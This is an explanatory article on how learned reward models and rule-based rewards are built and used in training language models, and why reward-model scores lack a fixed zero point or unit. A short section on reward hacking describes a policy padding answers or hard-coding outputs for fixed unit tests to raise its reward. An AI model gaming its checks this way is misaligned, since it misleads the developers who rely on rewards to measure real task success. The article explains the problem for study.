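# Why reward model scores are hard to interpret, and when rule-based rewards are preferable

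## What are learned rewards and rule-based rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that measures how well a system did at a task, and training makes actions with high rewards more frequent. For a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the action is a written response to a prompt. Developers obtain the reward in two main ways. A learned reward is the output of a reward model, a second neural network trained on judgements about which of two responses is better. A rule-based reward is computed by ordinary code, such as a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Developers use both in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, when they train it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests.

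### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a policy is any mapping from situations to probabilities of actions. Here, the policy is the language model being trained. In each training step, the policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch. The responses differ, for example in whether they solve a maths problem correctly, because the policy selects each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The reward model or the rule then assigns each response a number, called its reward. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make responses with higher rewards more probable and those with lower rewards less probable. The next step starts from the updated policy.

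*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the figures for one such run. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model for maths, code and logic problems, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each question. People could not read the resulting five million-plus responses while training is paused, so the grading has to be automatic.

Most recipes also hold the policy back. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right),$$

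where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward and π_θ the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy, and β sets the price of moving. An earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gives the usual reason for the penalty: it limits over-optimisation of the reward model. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses the same objective for training on rules, with r restricted to 0 or 1. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 when a learned model supplied the reward in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 in the rule-based run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though the two runs differ in much else.

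### Building a reward model

Learned rewards are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on post-training, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Such a poem has no correct answer, but a reader can still pick a favourite. Lambert argues for collecting comparisons because judging is far easier than writing. Annotators sometimes also mark how much better the preferred response is (early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale), but almost all developers reduce these marks to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

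A language model or code can label a pair of responses instead of a person. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had another of its language models judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. If a prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters, a developer can sample one response with that instruction and another without it, then use a simple code check to confirm which one is in lowercase. A reward model trained on such pairs still gives a learned reward, because the network, not the check, produces the score during the policy's training.

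*Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, describes how developers build the network. They start from an existing language model, which turns the text so far into a vector of numbers and normally uses that vector to predict the next token. They add a small linear layer that instead converts the vector at the end of the response into one number, the score for that response to the prompt. They then train the network on the preference pairs, commonly in a single pass, since further passes tend to overfit.

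Training needs a link between scores and preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies one. It gives each competing item a strength p > 0 and assumes that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, turns this into

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

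The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the actual label. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

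If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the weights is larger. Minimising the average loss over all pairs means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. The loss for each pair depends only on the difference between its two scores.

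### Writing a rule

A rule needs no training, but it needs something to check against. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems with known answers. In one problem, simplified here, a farmer has 200 gallons of milk and sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon, and the solver must work out how much she earns. The reference answer is 616. Suppose the prompt instructs the policy to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that draws a frame. A short program extracts the contents of the box and compares them with 616. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working above the box. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines its entire reward in one line: 1 if a function finds the response equivalent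 to the reference answer, otherwise 0.

For code, the rule is to run the response against tests. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and two unit tests check that [3, 1, 2] gives 2 and that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2.5. A function that sorts the list and returns a single element from the middle passes the first test and fails the second. Under a pass-or-fail reward it earns 0, just like a function that crashes. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, also allows verifiable rewards on a scale from 0 to K, so a developer could give credit for each test passed.

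Rules can also be used to score some tasks outside maths and code. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team assembled 29,946 training prompts, each with a function to check the response. Half of the prompts (14,973) constrain the form of the response, as in the lowercase example. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none. The team chose the value of 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further.

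### From rewards to an update

A raw reward does not settle which way to push the policy. Whether 1.3 is a good score depends on what else the policy might have written. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard algorithm, handles this with a value model, a further network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, in which the other responses to the same prompt serve as the yardstick. For a group of G responses with rewards r_1, …, r_G, the advantage of response i is

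$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Like PPO, GRPO also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to keep single updates small.

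The formula accepts rewards of either kind. Some invented groups of four responses show what it does to them:

| Source of the reward | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.39, 0.28, −0.28, −1.39 |
| Rule, one response correct | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Rule, all responses correct | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all responses to a prompt get the same reward, the reward provides no training signal for that prompt. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that prompts the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong produce large advantages, because their standard deviation is small. For example, if 8 of 16 responses are correct, each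 correct one has an advantage of 1, compared with 3.9 when only one is correct.

GRPO began with learned rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, a reward model scored 64 responses per question. The paper presents GRPO's group comparison as a good match for reward models because they also learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. The labels used to train that reward model, however, came from a rule that checked final answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used the same formula with rule-based rewards. Rule-based rewards can also be used with other algorithms, as Lambert and colleagues did with PPO.

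### Reward hacking

The algorithm raises the reward regardless of what the reward tracks. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure, or at the expense of it. If a reward model favours long answers, a policy can raise its reward by padding. If the unit tests for a function use a few fixed inputs, a policy can pass them all with code that recognises those inputs and returns stored outputs.

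Cobbe and colleagues found a related problem without using reinforcement learning. They sampled many solutions to each maths problem and kept the one that a learned grader ranked highest. Accuracy improved up to 400 samples per problem, then began to fall. They attribute this to wider searches being more likely to find wrong solutions that the grader ranks highly. Reinforcement learning searches much harder than this, and DeepSeek cited reward hacking as a reason for not using neural reward models on its reasoning tasks.

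### Words with more than one meaning

Cobbe and colleagues used the word "verifier" for the neural network that graded solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained a language model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Lambert recounts that later authors named this kind of network an outcome reward model. Other writers use "verifier" for a few lines of code. Wu (2025) notes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* that a reward model may be called a verifier or evaluator, and adopts a definition broad enough to include hand-written rules.

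The term "rule-based" can also mislead, because the rules may be applied by a learned model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI wrote rules for how a chatbot should handle unsafe requests. They broke the rules into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the response contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. Ordinary code cannot reliably decide whether a sentence is judgmental, so a language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The total reward was the score from a conventional reward model plus a weighted sum of features built from these probabilities. The verdicts depended on which model applied the rules: on examples the researchers labelled by hand, mean accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest grading model to 94% for the largest.

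*Tülu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, in November 2024. Lambert and colleagues used it for a method that keeps the usual objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, and they acknowledged that the method simplifies earlier ones. Definitions have since varied in strictness. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* requires deterministic signals that a program can check, while *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) requires only that the signal be automatically checkable and not come from a model of human preferences.

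Below, a verifier is any procedure that checks whether a response meets a stated criterion. It is rule-based if it is ordinary code and model-based if it is a neural network, like the grader of Cobbe and colleagues. RLVR means training a policy on a verifier's results instead of a preference score. A rule-based reward is always computed by ordinary code, usually as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. That excludes OpenAI's "rule-based rewards", which are closer to a rubric, a written list of criteria that a model uses to grade a response. "Reward model" refers only to a neural network trained on preferences or ratings, and "score" only to its output.

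### A short history

Preference learning came first. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated robotics using a reward model that had learned from human comparisons of short video clips. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, applied the approach to general instruction-following. Lambert and colleagues credit it with pioneering the early post-training recipe of tuning a model first on instructions and then on preferences. Training on checked answers or executed code also existed before 2024, but mostly for single skills. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, and *Tülu 3* introduced the name RLVR that November. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* reported strong reasoning from rewards on final answers alone, and rule-based training spread quickly. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists ten follow-up papers on GRPO, some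 of which change the optimisation while others change how the policy samples its responses. By September 2025 *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* described RLVR as a leading post-training method for maths and code. Reward models stayed in use, and the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1 applied rules to reasoning prompts and reward models to general ones.

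## Why does a reward model's score have no fixed scale?

A reward model's score has no zero point or unit set by definition, unlike the Celsius scale, which was based on the freezing and boiling points of water. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. The loss constrains the unit only when annotators disagree and the model fits the disagreement recorded in the data.

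### The zero point

Take any reward model r and add a prompt offset, a number c(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the response. Call the result r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses to x,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every preference pair. They also rank the responses to each prompt identically, so they have the same accuracy on any test set of pairs. More comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot distinguish r from r′. *Poolwise* (2026) gives this proof and notes that c may also depend on anything the responses to a prompt have in common.

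Suppose a reward model gives two poems about a goldfish scores of 2.0 and −0.2, and two solutions to a geometry problem scores of 12.0 and 9.8. The gap in each pair is 2.2, and σ(2.2) is 0.90, so the model predicts that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response 90% of the time. The weaker solution scores 7.8 points more than the stronger poem, but that doesn't mean it is better, because the loss depends only on gaps between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting 20 from all geometry scores would give the solutions −8.0 and −10.2 without changing the loss. For the same reason, a negative score does not mean that a response is bad.

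The offsets can dominate the scores. *Poolwise* also calculates the share of score variance that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. Depending on the choice of c, that share can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

In practice, nobody chooses the offset c. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as a set of separate Bradley–Terry models, one per prompt, that share weights. The offsets therefore depend on the initial weights and on how the network generalises across prompts. They need not be random and might track something useful, such as how well a typical response handles the prompt, but the loss does not correct them if they don't.

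When a reward model is trained on ratings instead, the rating scale supplies both the zero point and the unit of its scores. Suppose annotators rate two responses 4 and 2 on a five-point scale, and the network learns to predict each rating by minimising the squared error. Scores of 4 and 2 have no error. Scores of 14 and 12 have the same gap but a squared error of 100 each, and scores of 8 and 4, which double the ratings, have squared errors of 16 and 4. *Poolwise* shows algebraically that the expected error for a prompt includes the square of the difference between the model's average score and the raters' average rating, so training pulls the two averages together.

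An outcome reward model, which learns from correct-or-incorrect labels, also has a fixed reference point. For any prompt, an output of 0 before the logistic function means a 50% chance that the response is correct.

### The unit

Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the gaps. If the poems' scores double to 4.0 and −0.4, the ranking stays the same but the gap becomes 4.4 and the predicted preference rises from 90% to 98.8%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the log-odds of the preference,

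$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. That gives the unit a meaning, provided the predicted probabilities match how often people actually prefer one response to the other.

Disagreement is what allows the data to enforce this. Suppose many annotators judge the same pair and 10% of them choose the second response. Widening the gap lowers the loss on the other 90% of labels but raises it on these. The average loss is smallest where σ(gap) = 0.9, at a gap of about 2.2. If nobody ever chooses the second response, nothing pushes back:

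| Gap | Implied preference | Average loss, 10% of labels disagree | Average loss, no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75.0% | 0.397 | 0.287 |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| 4.4 | 98.8% | 0.452 | 0.012 |
| 8.8 | 99.98% | 0.880 | 0.0002 |

In the last column the loss falls towards 0 without reaching it, so no finite gap is best.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response typically enters only one comparison, so there is usually no second label for the same pair that could disagree with the first. Disagreement can still appear across similar pairs. For example, annotators might prefer the longer of two poems in most cases but not all. A network that treats those pairs alike will learn moderate score gaps, but one with enough capacity can fit each label individually and keep widening the gaps.

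Hong and colleagues traced the widening to the hidden state, the vector that a reward model's final linear layer multiplies by its weights to produce a score. They trained reward models of several sizes on 51,200 preference pairs. The length of the weight vector stayed near its starting value of 1. In the two 3-billion-parameter models they plotted, the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses kept growing during training, and so did the spread of those distances. The size of a score gap therefore depends partly on when training stopped and on any regularisation, meaning extra terms that discourage large scores or weights. Training usually makes only one pass over the data, which limits the growth but does not give scores a fixed unit.

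Some developers have deliberately changed how a score gap corresponds to a preference. Llama 2, a 2023 language model from Meta, used a reward model loss that subtracts a margin from the gap before applying the logistic function. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators rate the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3. If 90% of annotators agree on the winner, the gap that minimizes the loss is now 5.2 instead of 2.2. Applying the logistic function to 5.2 without subtracting the margin gives a preference of 99.4% instead of 90%. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing smaller gains from it at scale.

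Even a perfectly fitted gap between two scores measures the difference in quality relative to the noise in annotators' judgement. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each annotator sees a response's true value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. Doubling the biases would halve the fitted gap for the same difference in value. The data determine only the ratio of that difference to the noise, so the model sets the noise scale to 1 by convention.

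*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows what happens without that convention. Its model learns a mean reward r and a standard deviation s for every response. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number then leaves every preference probability unchanged, so the unit becomes as arbitrary as the zero point. The remedy is two anchors, data on how likely a response's value is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. With normally distributed noise these probabilities are

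$$q_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_1}{s}\right), \qquad q_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_2}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two equations determine the two unknowns. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, then r is 1 and s is about 1. The thresholds do the work that freezing and boiling water do for Celsius.

The noise also varies with the annotator and the pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the true difference in value times an attention factor, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first option. When annotators split almost evenly, the two responses may be about equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few annotators noticed. A Bradley–Terry model gives the responses similar scores in both cases.

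Xing illustrates this with an older perception experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference on every trial. The slope that converts this difference into log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, a factor of six. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The experiment tested judgments of angles rather than prose, but the second result applies more generally because a single label records only which option was chosen. The size of the difference has to be estimated from how often each option is chosen across many labels.

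### What comparisons can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many comparisons. It covers sequential tasks in general, where an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and the response is the path from it.

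Comparisons of whole paths with Bradley–Terry noise determine the reward up to potential shaping, except that the rewards of steps no path can reach are also free. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and changes the reward of a step from s to s′ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole path, these terms cancel and leave only −Φ(start). When comparisons can involve paths with different starting states, Φ must be equal at all of those states, so only one constant is free. Preference pairs for reward models compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant, which is the prompt offset.

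Noise in annotators' choices helps us estimate the size of the gap between two paths' rewards, because annotators make more mistakes when the gap is small. If they never made a mistake, comparisons would show only the order of the paths, and doubling every reward would not change any of them. Skalse and colleagues stress how much this estimate depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

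*ResponseRank* (2025) explains the zero-point problem in terms of graph connectivity. In the graph, each item is a point and each comparison is an arrow from winner to loser. Bradley–Terry scores are identifiable up to one added constant if you can follow arrows from every item to every other item. Chess ratings roughly work this way, since players who have never met share opponents. Preference data form a separate graph for each prompt, often with just two points and one arrow. No arrow then leads back from the loser, so the gap between the two scores can widen endlessly.

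Reward models still produce usable scores because they predict each score from features of the text, so a comparison between two poems also affects the scores of similar poems. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently regular true reward, such a model recovers the reward up to a constant. Their set-up allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, and they argue for collecting these, which could in principle pin down the offsets between prompts. But someone would have to decide whether a good goldfish poem beats a mediocre geometry solution, and it is not obvious what that question means. *ResponseRank* concludes that comparing scores across two domains has no grounding when the training pairs never cross between them.

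### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this precision is unnecessary. A reward model is meant to find good responses, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward ranks the same response first. The model therefore only needs to give a higher score to whichever response has the higher true value, a requirement they call order consistency. The Bradley–Terry model is one way to achieve this. Another is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its pair. The classifier's output approximates the log-odds that the response beats a random opponent. This is a different unit from the Bradley–Terry gap, but it serves the same purpose if the order is right.

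The order of the scores is enough for picking the best of several samples, one of the settings that Sun and colleagues name. It may not be enough for training a policy that keeps producing a mixture of responses. Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 3. Policy P always gives the middle one and averages 1. Policy Q gives the worst and the best equally often and averages 1.5, so Q is better. If the 3 is replaced with 1.5, the order of the responses is unchanged, but Q's average drops to 0.75 and P is better. An unconstrained optimiser would avoid this problem by always giving the best response. With a penalty for drifting from the reference model, concentrating on one response increases the penalty, so the optimiser settles on a mixture and the sizes of the gaps between values influence the result. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for sequential tasks, where the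 order of outcomes alone is not enough to find the best policy if the environment is random.

### Preferences that fit no score

Sometimes there is no true score for the data to reveal. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank poems A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. To match them, a scalar score would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three poems the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair.

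Xing shows that a score exists if and only if the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and that the score is then unique up to an added constant. In the poem example, each log-odds is 0.69 and the loop sums to 2.08, so no score exists. The condition is stricter than an absence of circular majorities. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, a score exists only if the share who prefer A to C is 69%.

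Fitting a score anyway can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, B is truly better than C, and most annotators judge each pair correctly. About 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, but 88% prefer B to C because C's flaws are much easier to see next to B than next to A. The fitted scores put B first because its large win over C outweighs its loss to A.

Xing tested for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare responses from two anonymous chatbots. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where a true score existed. A share this large would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time. The misfit is small, about 0.003 bits per vote, and the evidence weakens (p = 0.06) when ties count as half a win. The votes also pool many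 prompts and visitors, so the loops could come from mixing groups, as in the poem example. The test covers scores for whole chatbots, not for responses to one prompt. On this evidence, a single score is only a slightly wrong model of pooled preferences.

### Does training need a scale?

An arbitrary zero point does not change which policy is best. Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt x raises every policy's expected reward on that prompt by exactly c(x). The drift penalty does not depend on the reward, so including it does not change this. PPO's value model has to learn the offset, but the offset cancels once the model's predictions are accurate.

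The unit does matter when the objective includes a drift penalty. Doubling the scores gives

$$\mathbb{E}[2r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\right),$$

and the factor of 2 in front does not affect which policy is best. Doubling the scores is therefore the same as halving β. The best policy for this objective has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

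If the reference model gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by 2.2, the best policy at β = 1 gives the higher-scoring one 90% of the time. Doubling the scores or halving β raises that to 98.8%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt multiplies both responses' weights by the same factor, so the percentages don't change. A reward model that has wider gaps because it trained for longer can therefore push the policy further from the reference model at the same β, so a β that worked with one reward model is at best a starting guess for another.

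GRPO removes both the offset and the unit. If every reward in a group changes from r to ar + c, with a > 0, the mean changes in the same way and the standard deviation is multiplied by a. Subtracting the mean removes c, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. *DeepSeekMath* puts the drift penalty in the objective separately from these normalised rewards, so doubling the scores no longer has the same effect as halving β.

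The price is that GRPO cannot tell a large gap from a trivial one:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 5.10, 5.11, 5.12, 5.13 | 5.115 | 0.01118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the best response to the worst 95% of the time in the first group and 51% of the time in the second, yet the policy receives the same push in both. Normalisation multiplies differences in the second group by about 90, even though a difference of a hundredth of a point may reflect only a quirk of the network. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator helps only if it is not tiny compared with the standard deviation. Leaving out the division would keep small gaps small, but the arbitrary unit would then determine the size of the updates.

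### Conventions for the zero point

Since the data do not determine a zero point, developers and statisticians choose one. Before reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT team added a constant to the reward model's scores so that responses written by its human labellers averaged 0. A positive score then meant, roughly, that a response was better than a typical human demonstration. The constant was the same for every prompt, so it did not remove the differences in offset between prompts.

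Hong and colleagues build a convention for zero into training by adding a penalty equal to the square of each batch's average score, times a weight. This pulls the overall average towards zero but only weakly discourages offsets that differ between prompts, because high and low offsets can cancel within a batch. They aimed more to restrain extreme scores than to define a zero. They report that, with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty led to policies with 40% shorter responses and a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbots.

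Setting a zero point for each prompt requires a reference response to that prompt. Subtracting the reference's score from another response's score cancels the prompt-dependent offset c(x), because both scores contain it. The difference measures how much better the response is than the reference, so zero points are comparable across prompts only to the extent that the references are similar in quality.

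## Can scores be compared across prompts or read as probabilities?

Picking the best of eight answers to one question involves a single prompt, so the prompt offset, the constant that preference training leaves free, has no effect on the choice. Other uses of a reward model mix prompts. A developer who filters a dataset by keeping the top 30% of scores is comparing scores for poems with scores for geometry solutions. The same is true of a developer who accepts every response that scores above 5. *Poolwise* sorts the common decisions by what happens when all scores for one prompt rise by the same amount:

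| Decision | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|
| Choose between responses to one prompt | None |
| Pick the best of n responses to one prompt | None |
| Compare two policies' average scores on the same prompts | Cancels |
| Keep the top fraction of a dataset with many prompts | Can change which responses stay |
| Accept every response above one threshold | Can change which responses pass |

Average reward model scores are a fair way to compare policies only if every policy answers the same prompts. In one check, *Poolwise* randomly assigned different mixes of prompts to five language models and ranked the models by average score, repeating this 20 times. The ranking differed from the ranking on the full prompt set in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments, depending on the reward model. Prompt length is one possible source of these errors. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, responses to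 the longer half of the single-turn prompts scored up to 0.39 standard deviations lower than responses to the shorter half, although human ratings of the two halves were nearly equal.

Scores from two different reward models are even harder to compare, because they share neither a zero point nor a unit. If one model gives a response 3 and another gives it 5, the second does not necessarily rate the response more highly. Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark instead.

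### What benchmarks measure

RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, consists of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct on a prompt if it gives the better response the higher score. Since both responses answer the same prompt, an offset that depends only on the prompt changes both scores equally and doesn't affect the result.

Suppose two responses to one prompt deserve ratings of 4 and 3, and two responses to another deserve 1 and 0. One reward model scores them 4, 3, 1 and 0. A second scores them 4, 3, 11 and 10. Both models have 100% accuracy because they rank the responses to each prompt correctly. But a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses of the four would get the two best with the first model and the two worst with the second.

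*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of reward model benchmarks in general. Two other benchmarks it uses, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, also test choices between two responses. Part of a fourth, PPE, tests whether a model can pick the best of several responses, but still within one prompt. Accuracy on pairs also ignores the size of the gap, so a model that is right by 0.01 points gets the same result as one that is right by 10. A high benchmark result therefore doesn't show whether scores are comparable across prompts or whether gaps correspond to probabilities.

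### Selecting from a mixed pool

The *Poolwise* protocol measures the quality of a filtered dataset directly. It starts with a pool of responses to many prompts, each labeled for quality independently of the reward model. It keeps the highest-scoring fraction of the pool, fixed in size, and averages the labels of those responses. Random selection gives a baseline, and sorting by the labels themselves gives an upper bound. The protocol reports accuracy within prompts separately.

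The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, with four responses each. One annotator had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored all 1,512 responses, and the researchers kept the 454 (30%) that each model scored highest. Their average rating was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and a highest possible average of 3.73. Selecting by raw score therefore produced between two fifths and just over half of the possible gain over random selection.

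Most of the shortfall came from comparisons between prompts. Someone who knew the ratings could raise the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points by choosing how many responses to keep from each prompt, while still taking them in the reward model's order. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055. Both figures overstate what a better reward model could gain, because single ratings contain noise that no model can predict. Still, ranking responses to the same prompt, which is the skill benchmarks test, accounts for little of the gap on this dataset.

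An obvious remedy is to give each prompt its own zero point. The researchers sampled 12 reference responses to each prompt from two small language models, scored them, and subtracted their average from the scores of the four candidates. This "centring" keeps the order of the responses to every prompt. It made the selection worse for all six models:

| Reward model | Training data | Raw scores | After centring | Selected responses replaced |
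|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | Pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | Pairs | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% |

The losses range from 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the first model, centring replaced half of the selected responses. Those added had an average rating of 2.65 and those removed had 3.31, so the selection's average fell by half of the difference, or 0.33. The new selection was only 0.11 points better than random selection.

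Centring fails here because some prompts had better responses than others. About a quarter of the variance in human ratings lay between prompts. The reference responses presumably also score well on prompts where most models do well, so subtracting their average removes this difference. An above-average answer to a question that every model gets wrong can then outrank an average answer to a question that every model handles well. After centring, the third of prompts with the highest-rated candidates lost 29 to 102 places in the selection, and the third with the lowest-rated candidates gained 28 to 91. A developer who wants equal coverage of all prompts might accept that, but centring is a poor choice for one who wants the most helpful responses.

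The loss appeared at every retention rate from 10% to 70%. It also appeared when two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated the responses directly, with losses of 0.10 and 0.22 points respectively. On IFEval, where code checks whether a response follows instructions about its form, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of 500 news articles, it reduced the share of key facts that the selected summaries covered for five of the six models, though one of those drops was within the margin of error. The share barely changed for the sixth model, ArmoRM.

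### What the offset contains

These results are surprising because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the offset. The offset could have been pure noise, in which case centring would have improved selection. Yet the two models that centring hurt most had both been trained on preference pairs.

A likely explanation is that the same network scores the responses to every prompt. It learns from comparisons to detect features that distinguish good responses from bad ones, such as whether the text answers the question. Those features raise the score wherever they occur, so if all four responses to a prompt have them, all four scores are high. Consistent with this, a prompt's average score on HelpSteer correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", the correlation fell to between −0.03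 and 0.15. The useful part of the offset evidently depends on how well the responses fit their prompt.

Prior exposure could explain some of the effect, since ArmoRM and DPA had HelpSteer ratings in their training data. But the Tulu-3 reward model was trained on neither HelpSteer nor HelpSteer2, and centring still lowered its result by 0.15 points.

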